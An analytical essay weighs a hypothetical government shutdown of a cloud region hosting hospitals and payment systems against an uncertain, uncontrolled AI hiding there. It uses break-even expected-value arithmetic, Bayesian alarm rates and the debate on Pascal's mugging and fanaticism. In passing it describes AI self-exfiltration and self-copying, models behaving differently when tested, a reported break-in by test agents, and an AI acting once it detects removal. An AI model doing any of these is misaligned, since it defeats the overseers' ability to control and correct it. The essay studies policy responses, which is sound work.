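# Weighing an uncertain AI catastrophe against certain harm to hospitals and payments

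## When an uncontrolled AI shares servers with hospitals and payment systems

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. One way to stop such a system is a shutdown, which means disabling the servers, network or power it runs on. But commercial servers usually have many users, so a shutdown can also cut off hospitals and payment companies. Past outages give some idea of how much harm that does, but nobody can measure the probability of the catastrophe that the shutdown would prevent. People disagree about how to weigh that catastrophe against the harm from the shutdown.

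Suppose a government's analysts find suggestive but inconclusive signs that an uncontrolled AI is running on rented machines in a cloud region in another country. The same region hosts patient records for several hospitals and a card payment processor's systems. The government can disable the region for 72 hours, but it has to decide within hours, because an AI that can copy itself may be running elsewhere by the next day. Disabling the region would cut off doctors from their records and stop shoppers from using their cards, possibly over a false alarm, but if the analysts are right, waiting may lose the best chance of containing the AI.

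The AI in this cloud-region case is hypothetical, but the loss of a region has a real precedent. On 1 March 2026, drones struck Gulf data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes this as the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres. IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* reports that the damage knocked out banking apps and payment platforms, and The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reports that government bodies were also affected.

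### Why a shutdown may not spare the other customers

Cloud computing means renting computing power over a network from a provider that owns the machines. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), which sets out the US standards institute's recommended definition, lists sharing as an essential feature. The provider pools its processing, storage, memory and bandwidth, serves many customers from the pool, and reassigns capacity as demand shifts. A customer may be able to choose a country or data centre but generally does not know exactly where its work is running.

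A shared cloud region is a group of data centres in one area whose machines serve many unrelated customers at once. AWS's *Regions and Availability Zones* describes a region as at least three "availability zones" within 100 km of each other, each with one or more data centres and independent power, cooling and physical security. AWS has 39 such regions. According to AWS, other providers often call a single data centre a region, so the word can cover very different amounts of hardware.

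The zones exist so that a fire or a power cut in one leaves the others running. Customers have to set up their systems to use more than one zone, and AWS warns that anyone who hosts everything in a single location loses all of it if that location fails. In the Gulf, the strikes took out two of the three zones in the UAE region at the same time. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this broke recovery plans that relied on a neighbouring zone. Backups in a distant region would have helped, but each customer was responsible for arranging them. A government that disables a whole region also takes out every zone in it.

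The least disruptive option is to ask the provider to suspend only the accounts that the AI is using. This works only if someone knows which accounts those are and the AI has no others. Mell and Grance's definition of cloud computing includes self-service, in which customers obtain more servers automatically without dealing with anyone at the provider, so a program with working credentials could keep adding machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted in February that models could not reliably pass the identity checks for opening cloud accounts, but stolen accounts would presumably get around those checks.

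Tools for singling out AI work inside a data centre are immature. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, graded the readiness of various controls and found no technological hurdle to restricting AI across a whole data centre, for instance with kill-switches on chips. Monitoring or restricting AI through software got their lowest grade, for measures without even a working prototype. They call the grades preliminary and were mainly assessing tools for a coordinated halt to AI development, so the results apply only loosely to an emergency. They do suggest that controls on a whole data centre are closer to ready than more selective ones. Cutting the power is less selective still. During the Gulf strikes, fire crews reportedly cut the supply to entire clusters of data centres, and Outlook Business' *AWS UAE Data Center Hit Amid Iran-Israel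 War, Regional Services Disrupted* (2026) put the number of core cloud services affected at around a dozen.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives the fullest treatment of such measures, sorting them into three classes by the severity of the incident. Class 0 measures are confined to a single facility. Class 1 includes shutting down particular computing clusters or cloud regions, so it covers the cloud-region case. Class 2 measures disable critical infrastructure such as the power supply. Gruetzemacher expects few incidents to call for disabling just two or three data centres, because an AI that has spread beyond one has probably spread to many. He concedes in a footnote that indiscriminate disruption "may be necessary, if not likely".

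If the AI has already spread, the government in the hypothetical case would cause all of the collateral harm by disabling one region, and perhaps do very little good. The argument for acting within hours depends on catching the AI during what Gruetzemacher calls the self-exfiltration window, a short phase in which it already operates independently but has no redundant copies and still needs identifiable machines. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this window is still open.

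The region is also in another country, so the government may have no legal authority over the people who run it. Gruetzemacher observes that containing an entrenched system will take either coordination between states or unilateral violations of sovereignty. Some of the patients and shoppers who would be harmed are citizens of another state and have no say over the government that decides.

### When a costly shutdown counts as regaining control

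The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out three conditions for loss of control, and not every misbehaving program on a rented server meets them. The system needs the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. The Report lists cloud platforms among its examples of critical environments because a system with access to them could create new computing resources for itself or copy out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In February 2026, the Report judged that current systems showed only early signs of the relevant capabilities. That judgment predates the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

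*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) words the definition a little differently, requiring that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The cloud-region case arguably fails that test, because switching off the region is a clear enough path, though a costly one. Under the Report's wording, the case can qualify because of that cost, and the harm to hospitals and payments is a large part of it. Gruetzemacher builds his framework on the Report's wording. In his view, scenarios where regaining control is extremely costly need a response plan, whereas the only useful work on scenarios where it is impossible is to prevent them.

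### Proportionality without known probabilities

Judging proportionality means deciding whether the harm an action causes is acceptable given the harm it is meant to avert. In the cloud-region case, that depends on how bad the catastrophe would be, how likely it is, whether 72 hours without the region would prevent it, and whether a milder measure would work as well. Gruetzemacher's rule that the response must match the severity of the incident covers the first of these. He requires extremely high-confidence verification for Class 2 measures, but he leaves the detection and verification of incidents outside his framework and admits in a footnote that verification may not come quickly. The government in the hypothetical case therefore has to decide without guidance from the framework on how to detect and verify the incident.

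Expected value is the standard way to put severity and probability together. Take each possible outcome of an action, multiply its value *v* by its probability *p*, and add up the results:

EV = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*v*ₙ

By this calculation, a 10% chance of losing 1,000 lives counts the same as losing 100 for certain, and the decision-maker picks the action with the best total. The formula requires a value for every *p*.

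Economists, following Frank Knight, speak of risk when probabilities are known and uncertainty when they are not. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI catastrophe is clearly a case of uncertainty. They say a probability must be based either on a reference class of similar past events, as when a car insurer counts accidents, or on a precise model, as in poker. They argue that AI catastrophe has neither a reference class nor a precise model, so the published figures are personal judgments, which often differ by orders of magnitude. They therefore consider expected-value calculations using these figures unviable.

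*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, replies that by this standard hardly any large political risk has a grounded probability. Its example is nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as less speculative than an AI catastrophe. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once disagreed by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of dying in one. The AI Futures Project concedes that AI risk is harder to estimate but calls this a difference of degree.

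They seem right that there is no sharp line, but the degree still matters. A government would probably do the same thing at 16% as at 40%, and might well do the opposite at 0.01%. In the cloud-region case, investigators could, given time, use server logs to determine whether the AI is in the region. It is much harder to determine whether the AI would cause a catastrophe, because there is no record of earlier cases to count. Even if it is there and would cause one, the 72 hours might not be enough.

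### "Speculative" and "certain"

People who oppose drastic action against an uncontrolled AI often call the threat speculative. This can mean that the catastrophe is improbable, that nobody has measured its probability, or that nothing like it has ever happened. An objection that works for one of these meanings may fail for another, because a catastrophe that is unmeasured or unprecedented could still be likely.

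Narayanan and Kapoor use "speculative" in yet another way. For them, a risk is speculative if we do not know whether the true risk is zero and further research could tell us. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more observations settled the matter. The example is odd because astronomers had measured the probability and asteroids have hit the Earth before, so of the three everyday senses only "improbable" fits. In their sense, whether an AI is hiding in the cloud region is also speculative, and the natural response is to look for it. The hypothetical case is hard because looking takes longer than a few hours.

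The AI Futures Project's second objection does not depend on definitions. They argue that great uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if one were certain of being safe. They cite the economist Tyler Cowen's account, from 3 March 2020, of two camps on the new coronavirus. One extrapolated the growth in cases. The other thought the very bad scenarios needed too many unproven assumptions, and it was wrong. The AI Futures Project also mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, which came to nothing, and asks only that people use the best tools they have for deciding under uncertainty. Under the related precautionary principle in international law, lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage.

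This reply is only partly fair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who want to respond to the danger with early-warning systems, more evidence and policies that would help no matter which view of AI turns out to be right. That is sensible advice for the years before an emergency, but a government with a few hours left can use only what those preparations have already produced. The coronavirus example is also less helpful to that government than it seems, because a mistaken shutdown would also harm people.

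The "certain" harm is also only partly certain. If a government disables a region, services there will almost certainly stop, but the resulting harm can only be estimated. It depends on how many customers keep working copies in another region and how well hospitals can work with paper records. Customers often do not know exactly where their data are stored, so nobody could, within a few hours, draw up a reliable list of those affected.

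The length of the outage is uncertain too. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon expected a prolonged recovery after the Gulf strikes because of the physical damage. A shutdown that leaves the hardware intact avoids that problem, but Gruetzemacher points out that if authorities restore service before they have eliminated the AI, they are back where they started. The 72 hours could therefore turn into a week. The harm described as certain then depends on how persistent the AI is, which is unknown.

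### Two bodies of evidence with no common unit

The evidence for the threat consists of forecasts, laboratory tests and near misses. The tests show what a system can do under test conditions, but no number of them can establish how often catastrophes would occur. Even what a system can do under test conditions has become harder to establish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests and can behave differently in deployment. It concludes that the evidence is still insufficient to determine whether and how present capabilities would grow into a loss-of-control risk.

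Estimates of the collateral harm can draw on counts of cancelled operations, failed payments and hours of downtime from real events. But those events were accidents, cyberattacks and a war, so anyone who uses the counts has to argue that a deliberate 72-hour shutdown would resemble them.

An official who lists the outages and the possible catastrophe in one table may give the catastrophe no weight, because the harm from outages has been counted and the catastrophe looks like guesswork. Another official, who enters billions of deaths for the catastrophe, will find that it outweighs the outages at almost any probability. Neither has learned anything new about the AI in the region. Forecasts, test results, outage counts, court judgments and past emergencies are each unreliable in different ways, so the sections below take them separately, beginning with the arithmetic that would compare the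 two harms if the missing probability were available.

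## Expected-value arithmetic and the break-even probability

Suppose the government in the cloud-region case counts only deaths and wants as few of them as possible. It then needs five quantities:

- *p*, the probability of catastrophe if the AI keeps running
- *e*, the share of that probability that the shutdown removes
- *M*, the number of deaths in the catastrophe
- *H*, the expected deaths from the shutdown itself, for instance among hospital patients
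- *r*, the probability that the shutdown sets off a catastrophe of the same size

If the government does nothing, the expected number of deaths is *pM*. If it disables the region, it causes *H* deaths. The original chance of catastrophe falls to *p*(1 − *e*), but the shutdown adds a new chance *r*. (Adding the two slightly overstates the total, which doesn't matter when both are small.) The shutdown saves lives in expectation when

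*pM* > *H* + [*p*(1 − *e*) + *r*]*M*

Moving the catastrophe terms to the left gives

(*p*·*e* − *r*)·*M* > *H*

and solving for *p* gives the break-even probability:

*p* > (*H*/*M* + *r*)/*e*

In this form, the government doesn't have to know *p*, only to judge whether it is above or below a threshold. In *The Limits of Quantification*, Sunstein (2014) recommends a similar method to US regulators who cannot quantify a rule's benefits. They should ask how large the benefits would have to be to justify the costs, and then whether benefits of that size are plausible. Sunstein had often met this problem when he ran the White House office that oversees federal regulation.

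### Two hypothetical cases

The values below are hypothetical and chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose the shutdown kills 200 people and *r* is zero for now.

In the extinction case, *M* is 8 billion, roughly everyone alive. The AI has probably copied itself elsewhere, so the shutdown would cut the probability of extinction by only a tenth (*e* = 0.1). *H*/*M* is 1 in 40 million, and dividing by 0.1 gives a break-even probability of 1 in 4 million. In the 10,000-death case, the shutdown would halve the probability of the disaster (*e* = 0.5). *H*/*M* is 2%, and dividing by 0.5 gives a break-even probability of 4%.

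The thresholds differ by a factor of 160,000. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, for example, would have to favour the shutdown in the extinction case but would oppose it in the 10,000-death case. The extinction case is close to what decision theorists call fanaticism, where a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighs any certain loss.

*H* leaves out a lot, including the harm from failed payments. That harm is mostly financial, so the government needs an exchange rate between money and deaths to include it. Sunstein describes the one US agencies use. If people will pay $90 each to eliminate a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, then 100,000 of them would together pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. At that rate, a payment outage costing $1.8 billion counts as another 200 deaths and doubles both thresholds, to 1 in 2 million and 8%. The extra damage could easily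 change the decision in the 10,000-death case but would hardly ever change it in the extinction case.

People's reactions to a measure can also kill. Mueller and Stewart's accounting of US homeland security, *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, includes 2,300 lives lost by the end of 2003 because of fear of flying and the inconvenience of extra passenger screening. A government that counts only patients who die during the outage would miss similar deaths, such as those of people who stay away from hospitals for weeks afterwards.

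*M* is also open to argument, because extinction would prevent all future lives, and anyone who counts those can make *M* as large as they like. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* rejects counting them as a basis for government policy, because doing so would impose extreme costs on people now living for minuscule reductions in risk, which most voters would not accept. It argues instead that many measures against catastrophe pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

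### When the shutdown carries the same stakes

Setting *r* to zero assumes that a shutdown cannot cause a disaster as bad as the one it is meant to prevent. That is a strong assumption when the shutdown disables infrastructure in another country, which might take it for an attack and retaliate. An AI that had been keeping quiet might also act as soon as it detected an attempt to remove it.

If *r* is 1 in 100,000 in the extinction case, the break-even probability becomes (1/40,000,000 + 1/100,000)/0.1, or roughly 1 in 10,000. Including this risk, which most people would ignore in daily life, raises the threshold about 400-fold.

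The reason is that the expected loss from *r* grows in proportion to *M*, while *H* stays fixed. Two hundred deaths are almost nothing next to 8 billion, but a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing 8 billion lives is 80,000 expected deaths, and that figure would be a thousand times larger if *M* were. When the stakes on both sides are very large, *M* cancels out and the threshold approaches *r*/*e*. The government then has to ask whether the shutdown removes more probability of catastrophe than it adds, and the answer doesn't depend on how many future generations it includes in *M*.

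This limits how much huge stakes can justify, but harm to hospitals still barely affects the threshold. In the revised extinction case, the 200 deaths account for about 0.25% of the threshold. If the shutdown killed 2,000 people instead, the threshold would rise by only about 2%.

*H* also includes any disaster smaller than extinction that a shutdown could set off, weighted by its probability. A 1 in 100,000 chance of a war that kills 100 million people adds 1,000 expected deaths, making *H* 1,200. In the 10,000-death case, that raises the threshold from 4% to 24%.

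People who argue from worst cases tend to leave out the risk that the policy itself causes a disaster. Bailey, a writer cited by the economics site Econlib (2016), asked advocates of drastic climate policy why nobody had applied the same worst-case analysis to the chance that bad government policy would wreck civilisation. His point also applies to shutdowns, but it doesn't settle the question, because *r* is as hard to estimate as *p*. If *r* is somewhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, the threshold in the extinction case is somewhere between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. The break-even method was meant to spare the government from estimating *p*, but here it requires an estimate of *r*.

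### How likely is it that the alarm is genuine?

The government is reacting to an alarm, and *p* depends on how often such alarms are right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer:

P(AI present | alarm) = P(alarm | AI present) × P(AI present) / P(alarm)

Suppose an uncontrolled AI is present in 1 of every 1,000 cases that analysts check, and their test detects 90% of those and wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 checks, 100 involve a real uncontrolled AI, and the test catches 90 of them. The other 99,900 produce 999 false alarms. So 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or 8.3%, are genuine.

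Uncontrolled AIs are rare, so even a fairly good test with a 1% false-alarm rate produces about eleven false alarms for each genuine one. Many people would guess that about 90% of alarms are genuine, because they confuse the chance of an alarm given an uncontrolled AI with the chance of an uncontrolled AI given an alarm. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share of genuine alarms from about 8% to 47%. Detecting every uncontrolled AI instead of 90% of them would raise it only to about 9%.

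To get *p*, the government has to multiply the 8.3% by the chance that a real uncontrolled AI would cause a catastrophe. In the 10,000-death case, that chance has to be at least 48% for *p* to reach the 4% threshold. In the original extinction case, with *r* at zero, a chance of about 1 in 330,000 would be enough.

### Waiting for a second test

An 8.3% chance that the alarm is genuine is a reason to test again if there is time. Suppose a second test takes a day, has the same error rates as the first, and makes its errors independently. The probability that the AI is there rises to 89% if the second test also raises an alarm and falls to 0.9% if it doesn't.

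In the 10,000-death case, if a real uncontrolled AI left running would have an 80% chance of causing the disaster, then *p* is 6.6%. This is above the threshold, so an immediate shutdown is better than never acting. Waiting for the second test may be better still, because the government would disable the region only if that test also raised an alarm, which would happen about 8% of the time. However, the AI may spread during the wait and make the shutdown less effective.

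| Option | Expected deaths averted | Expected deaths caused | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down now (*e* = 0.5) | 331 | 200 | 131 |
| Wait a day, AI does not spread (*e* = 0.5) | 298 | 17 | 281 |
| Wait a day, AI spreads (*e* = 0.2) | 119 | 17 | 102 |

If the AI stays where it is, waiting a day more than doubles the net benefit, because it avoids nearly all the shutdowns over false alarms. The two options break even when the delay halves *e*, from 0.5 to about 0.25. The government therefore needs to know whether a shutdown would be less than half as effective tomorrow as today, rather than exactly how fast the AI spreads. This calculation assumes that the catastrophe cannot happen during the delay, and any chance that it could would count against waiting.

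In the extinction case with *r* at zero, the second test is usually not worth waiting for, because the government would order the shutdown whatever the test found. Even a clear result would leave a 0.9% chance that the AI is there, which is enough to justify the shutdown unless fewer than 1 in 36,000 uncontrolled AIs would cause extinction.

A realistic *r* of 1 in 100,000 changes this. Suppose 1 in 200 uncontrolled AIs would cause extinction. The first alarm alone puts *p* at about 1 in 2,400, well above the threshold of 1 in 10,000. If a second test found no problem, *p* would fall to about 1 in 22,000, which is below the threshold, and the government should leave the region running. Counting the risks of a shutdown therefore also strengthens the case for checking the evidence first.

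All this depends on the second test being independent. If both tests rely on the same server logs and something has corrupted those logs, the second alarm adds very little evidence.

### A policy of acting on every alarm

A government that acts on one alarm will probably face others. If it disabled a region after each of the 1,089 alarms in the example, with the values from the 10,000-death case, the shutdowns would kill about 218,000 people, nearly 200,000 of them in response to false alarms, and avert an expected 360,000 deaths. Repetition multiplies the deaths caused and the deaths averted equally, so the policy looks exactly as good as the single decision did.

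But officials who judge each shutdown separately may dismiss risks that add up. *Thinking about the indeterminate*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology by Baruch Fischhoff, who studies judgment and decision-making, illustrates this with driving. Perhaps 1 trip in 5 million ends in a fatal accident, yet about 1 American in 100 dies in traffic. Similarly, if each shutdown has a 1 in 100,000 chance of setting off a catastrophe, the chance over 1,089 shutdowns is about 1.1%. If the catastrophe is extinction, that is a very large risk to take mostly in response to false alarms.

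The values won't stay constant either. After a few shutdowns, hospitals might move their records to systems that survive the loss of a region, which would lower *H*, or repeated outages might exhaust their staff, which would raise it.

The policy also gives other people a reason to fake alarms. Someone who wants to cut off a country's hospitals and card payments could get its government to do it, without attacking them, by planting convincing signs of an uncontrolled AI. If forgers doubled the false alarms in the example from 999 to 1,998, the share of genuine alarms would drop to 4.3%, and *p* in the 10,000-death case would drop from 6.6% to 3.4%, which is below the threshold. If the government kept acting on every alarm, it would then kill more people than it saved. If it stopped, it would ignore the 90 genuine alarms too, which would benefit an uncontrolled AI that could produce fake alarms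 itself.

A lower threshold is easier to exploit. If the threshold is 1 in 4 million, a forger only has to make officials very slightly suspicious. A government could reduce the incentive for forgery by requiring more evidence before it acts on signals that outsiders can fabricate, but it would then miss some real cases.

### Posner's defence of counting anyway

The best-known defence of applying cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes is *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) by Richard Posner, a US appeals judge who helped bring economics into legal reasoning. His main examples were asteroid strikes, a particle-accelerator accident, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. Parson notes in *The Big One* (2007), a review of the book, that Posner set aside superintelligent machines as a threat that would need decades of scientific advance. Applying his method to an uncontrolled AI therefore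 goes beyond his own use of it.

Posner (2006) reasons in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* that a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century kills an average of 2,500 a year, so a moderately priced measure that substantially reduced that toll would be worth having. In an op-ed, The Jerusalem Post's *Panic & predictability* (2006), he adds that politicians with short terms tend to neglect such risks because the disaster will probably strike after they have left office. He also said, in a talk reported in Resources for the Future's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005), that some hazards are "too weird for most people to take seriously". Calculating the expected annual deaths can counteract both kinds of neglect.

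Posner also insists on comparing annual costs with annual losses, not total losses. The equivalent mistake in the cloud-region case would be to use an estimate of the risk from all AI over the coming century as *p*, because one shutdown can only remove risk from the AI in that region.

For risks of unknown probability, he uses what he calls inverse cost-benefit analysis. He divides a government's annual spending on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. The result is the annual probability at which he thinks the spending would be about right. For a bioterrorist attack that kills 100 million Americans, he puts the loss at $1 quadrillion and the spending at $2 billion a year, which implies an annual probability of 1 in 500,000. He thinks the true probability is much higher and concludes that the United States spends too little. The calculation resembles Judge Learned Hand's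 rule in negligence law, under which someone is liable for omitting a precaution that costs less than the expected loss.

Inverse cost-benefit analysis is the break-even formula with *e* = 1 and *r* = 0, and with dollars in place of deaths. Parson's technical criticism is that it omits *e*. If no available measure can make a disaster less likely, the right amount to spend on prevention is zero, however terrible the disaster. Posner could omit *e* because he wanted only rough comparisons between numbers that were far apart. A government deciding on a shutdown needs to include it, because *e* may be very small if the AI has copies elsewhere.

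The more common objection is that the inputs are guesses. Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* points out that Posner gave no estimate of the true probability of the bioterrorist attack. It also argues that he should have counted intelligence work, military operations and medical research as spending on prevention. With those included, it guesses that the implied probability is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Parson guesses that the true probability is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. The two ranges overlap, so the conclusion that the United States spends too little no longer follows.

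Parson's example of the same problem is the particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. Posner estimates that the accelerator's benefits exceed its other costs by $400 million, but he then subtracts $500 million for the risk of annihilation, which makes it a bad investment. If he had used another laboratory's upper limit for the same probability, the risk would have cost only $10 million, and the accelerator would have been well worth building. Parson suspects that people would make such decisions on other grounds and construct the numbers afterwards.

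Other critics think Posner should have drawn a different lesson from his own book. Center for Effective Government's *Cost-benefit has its limits* (2005) presents a review by the law professor Lisa Heinzerling, who finds that his discussion of unknowable probabilities undermines the method he keeps defending. Healy (2004), in *Invading the Moon*, accepts that cost-benefit analysis is powerful when people agree on the terms of a decision, and useful as a rough guide for some time after that. But he thinks hard cases like the invasion of Iraq should make people question the method, and that Posner instead relies on it more because the choice is hard.

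Posner's defenders can reply that, even without stating any numbers, the government acts as though *p* were below the threshold if it lets the region run and above it if it disables the region. Sunstein similarly thinks regulators cannot avoid weighing the value of human dignity somehow. Stating a guess at least lets the public see if it is wrong. Even Parson grants that Posner's exercise imposes a "salutary discipline", since it makes people ask what the accelerator is for and what risks it poses. *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025) goes further and blames the method's failures on the political and ethical biases of the people who use it.

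The reply makes a convincing case for writing the numbers down, but a weaker one for letting them settle the decision. Fischhoff reads Posner himself as wanting economics to inform decisions, not dictate them. The costs of Posner's measures are also mostly financial, whereas a shutdown would kill patients who had no say in it. A calculation suited to budgets may not suit a decision that causes those deaths.

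Someone also has to do the calculation before the emergency. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, argues that cost-benefit analysis has played so small a part in US policy on catastrophic risks mainly for procedural rather than methodological reasons. Officials with a few hours to decide are unlikely to derive a threshold from scratch, but they could use one that an agency had prepared and outsiders had criticised. Revesz (2014), in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, welcomes break-even analysis as long as it doesn't divert effort from measuring what can be measured. For a shutdown, that would include the error rates of the detection tests and the number of patients who depend on each region.

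When regulators cannot estimate the missing numbers, Sunstein suggests that they state the conditions under which an action would be justified. In the 10,000-death case, the government could say that it will disable the region if it believes *p* is above 4%. An adviser who puts *p* at 1% and one who puts it at 10% then know that they disagree about the evidence for the threat. In the extinction case with *r* at 1 in 100,000, both estimates are far above the threshold. If the advisers still disagree about the shutdown, they should probably be arguing about *r* and *e*, or about whether a government should act on this kind of calculation.

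## Tiny probabilities, unknown probabilities and rules of precaution

In the extinction case, the break-even formula favours a shutdown that kills 200 people once the probability of extinction exceeds 1 in 4 million, provided the shutdown itself carries no risk of extinction. Many people would distrust a method that gives this result, and philosophers have examined that distrust using a thought experiment about a robbery.

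### Pascal's mugging

The robbery takes its name from Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), in which a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. Even 3^^^3, with one arrow fewer, is a tower of exponents more than 7 trillion threes high.

The stranger is almost certainly lying, but such a large number takes only a few symbols to write. Formal methods that give simpler hypotheses higher probabilities can therefore let the size of a threat grow much faster than its probability shrinks, and anyone who multiplies the two has to pay. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that would do the multiplication without noticing anything wrong. He would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than hand over the money, and he admitted he had no satisfactory solution.

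*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) gives a version with smaller numbers. The contents of Pascal's wallet are worth one happy day to him, and the mugger promises to use magic to give him extra days of life in return. Pascal puts the chance of this at 1 in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days. The expected return is 100 days, compared with the one day the wallet is worth. Pascal maximises expected value and finds no error in the arithmetic, so he hands over his wallet. If he had named a smaller probability, the mugger could have offered more days.

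*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* makes the mugger's argument without magic. The mugger, now in a pub, wants a pint and appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and the minuscule chance that an everyday action affects it.

Someone who opposes a shutdown might say that the government is falling for the same trick. Whether it is depends on its estimate of *p*. *Pascal's mugging*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the term requires a very small probability as well as very high stakes, and that people sometimes misapply it to anything with high stakes. A government that puts the probability of extinction at 1 in 100 is therefore not being mugged in this sense, but one that acts at 1 in 4 million might be, for example by someone who plants false signs of an uncontrolled AI.

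There is no agreed point at which a probability becomes tiny. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill compare acting on one-in-a-million chances to wearing a seatbelt. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum post, replies that people may wear seatbelts as a general policy against the much larger lifetime risk of dying in a crash. As in Fischhoff's driving example, a risk that looks tiny on one occasion may not be tiny when added up over many.

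### Fanaticism and the devil's deals

The general view behind the mugging is fanaticism, and Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, gives it an exact definition:

For any probability ε > 0, however tiny, and any finite value *v*, there is a finite value *V* so large that getting *V* with probability ε, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting *v* for certain.

A shutdown decision compares losses, and Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, states the matching claim for them. For every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse. So however many patients a shutdown killed, preventing a large enough catastrophe would justify it, even if the catastrophe's probability were barely above zero.

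The calculation in the extinction case is not fanatical when *M* is fixed at 8 billion, because the government should then leave the region running at any probability below 1 in 4 million. It becomes fanatical if someone lets *M* grow without limit, for example by counting every future generation.

Fanaticism is surprisingly hard to reject without accepting something else that looks wrong. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) begins with a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and reduces the probability by only 0.1% of its current value. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than 1 chance in 10²¹ of working, and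 dies that night.

There are only three ways to respond. The first is to accept the whole series, which makes a theory what Beckstead and Thomas call reckless, which is nearly the same as fanatical. The second is to reject some step in the series, which makes a theory timid, because it means turning down an arbitrarily larger prize to avoid an arbitrarily small drop in the probability of winning it. The third is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

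The same reasoning works for deaths. Suppose an official thinks that multiplying the number of deaths by ten and dividing the probability by five always makes a risk worse. Starting from 200 certain deaths, seven such steps lead to a 1 in 78,125 chance of 2 billion deaths, which the official must consider worse than the 200 certain deaths. The next step would require 20 billion deaths, more than the number of people alive. To reach probabilities as small as those in the mugging, the official would have to count people who don't exist yet.

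The most natural way to be timid about losses is to set a limit on how bad any number of deaths can be. Near that limit, further deaths hardly matter, so the importance of saving 200 hospital patients would oddly depend on how many people had died in earlier disasters. Wilkinson's related Egyptology objection is that nobody should have to study ancient Egypt to decide what to do now. A timid government would also sometimes accept a chance of a disaster, however large, to avoid a very slightly higher chance of a far smaller one. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity especially implausible for losses.

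Wilkinson adds a dilemma for anyone who rejects fanaticism. They must hold that some certain value *v* is at least as good as any prize at some tiny probability ε. If a large enough prize at ε beats some certain value smaller than *v*, then multiplying every outcome by the same factor can change which option is better, even though the options keep the same structure. If no prize at ε beats any certain value, however small, then there must be two almost identical probabilities such that a trivial benefit at the higher one beats an astronomical benefit at the lower one. Wilkinson considers both results more absurd than fanaticism.

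He also thinks that people's intuitions about small probabilities deserve little trust. He cites a study in which mock evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match led to about as many convictions as evidence with a 1 in a million chance. But recklessness has problems too. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless person who accepts a few weak assumptions must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite payoff. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues that such a person would in practice spend all their time looking for tiny differences in the probability of infinite value.

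The government can avoid most of this dispute by counting only people now alive. Its threshold is still low, but it comes from a finite estimate that others can challenge. Someone who thinks future generations must count can't avoid the dispute this way.

### Ignoring small probabilities

An obvious remedy is to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, as Monton (2019) recommends in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. Philosophers call this Nicolausian discounting because the idea goes back to a letter that the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1714.

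Monton argues partly from the fact that people live only once. Maximising expected value works well over a long series of gambles, but nobody lives long enough for the mugger's offers to average out. Wilkinson replies that this matters less in ethics, because many people make many separate decisions, and the gains and losses average out. That reply doesn't help much with extinction, because no later decisions could recover the loss, and two governments that gamble on the same AI would win or lose together.

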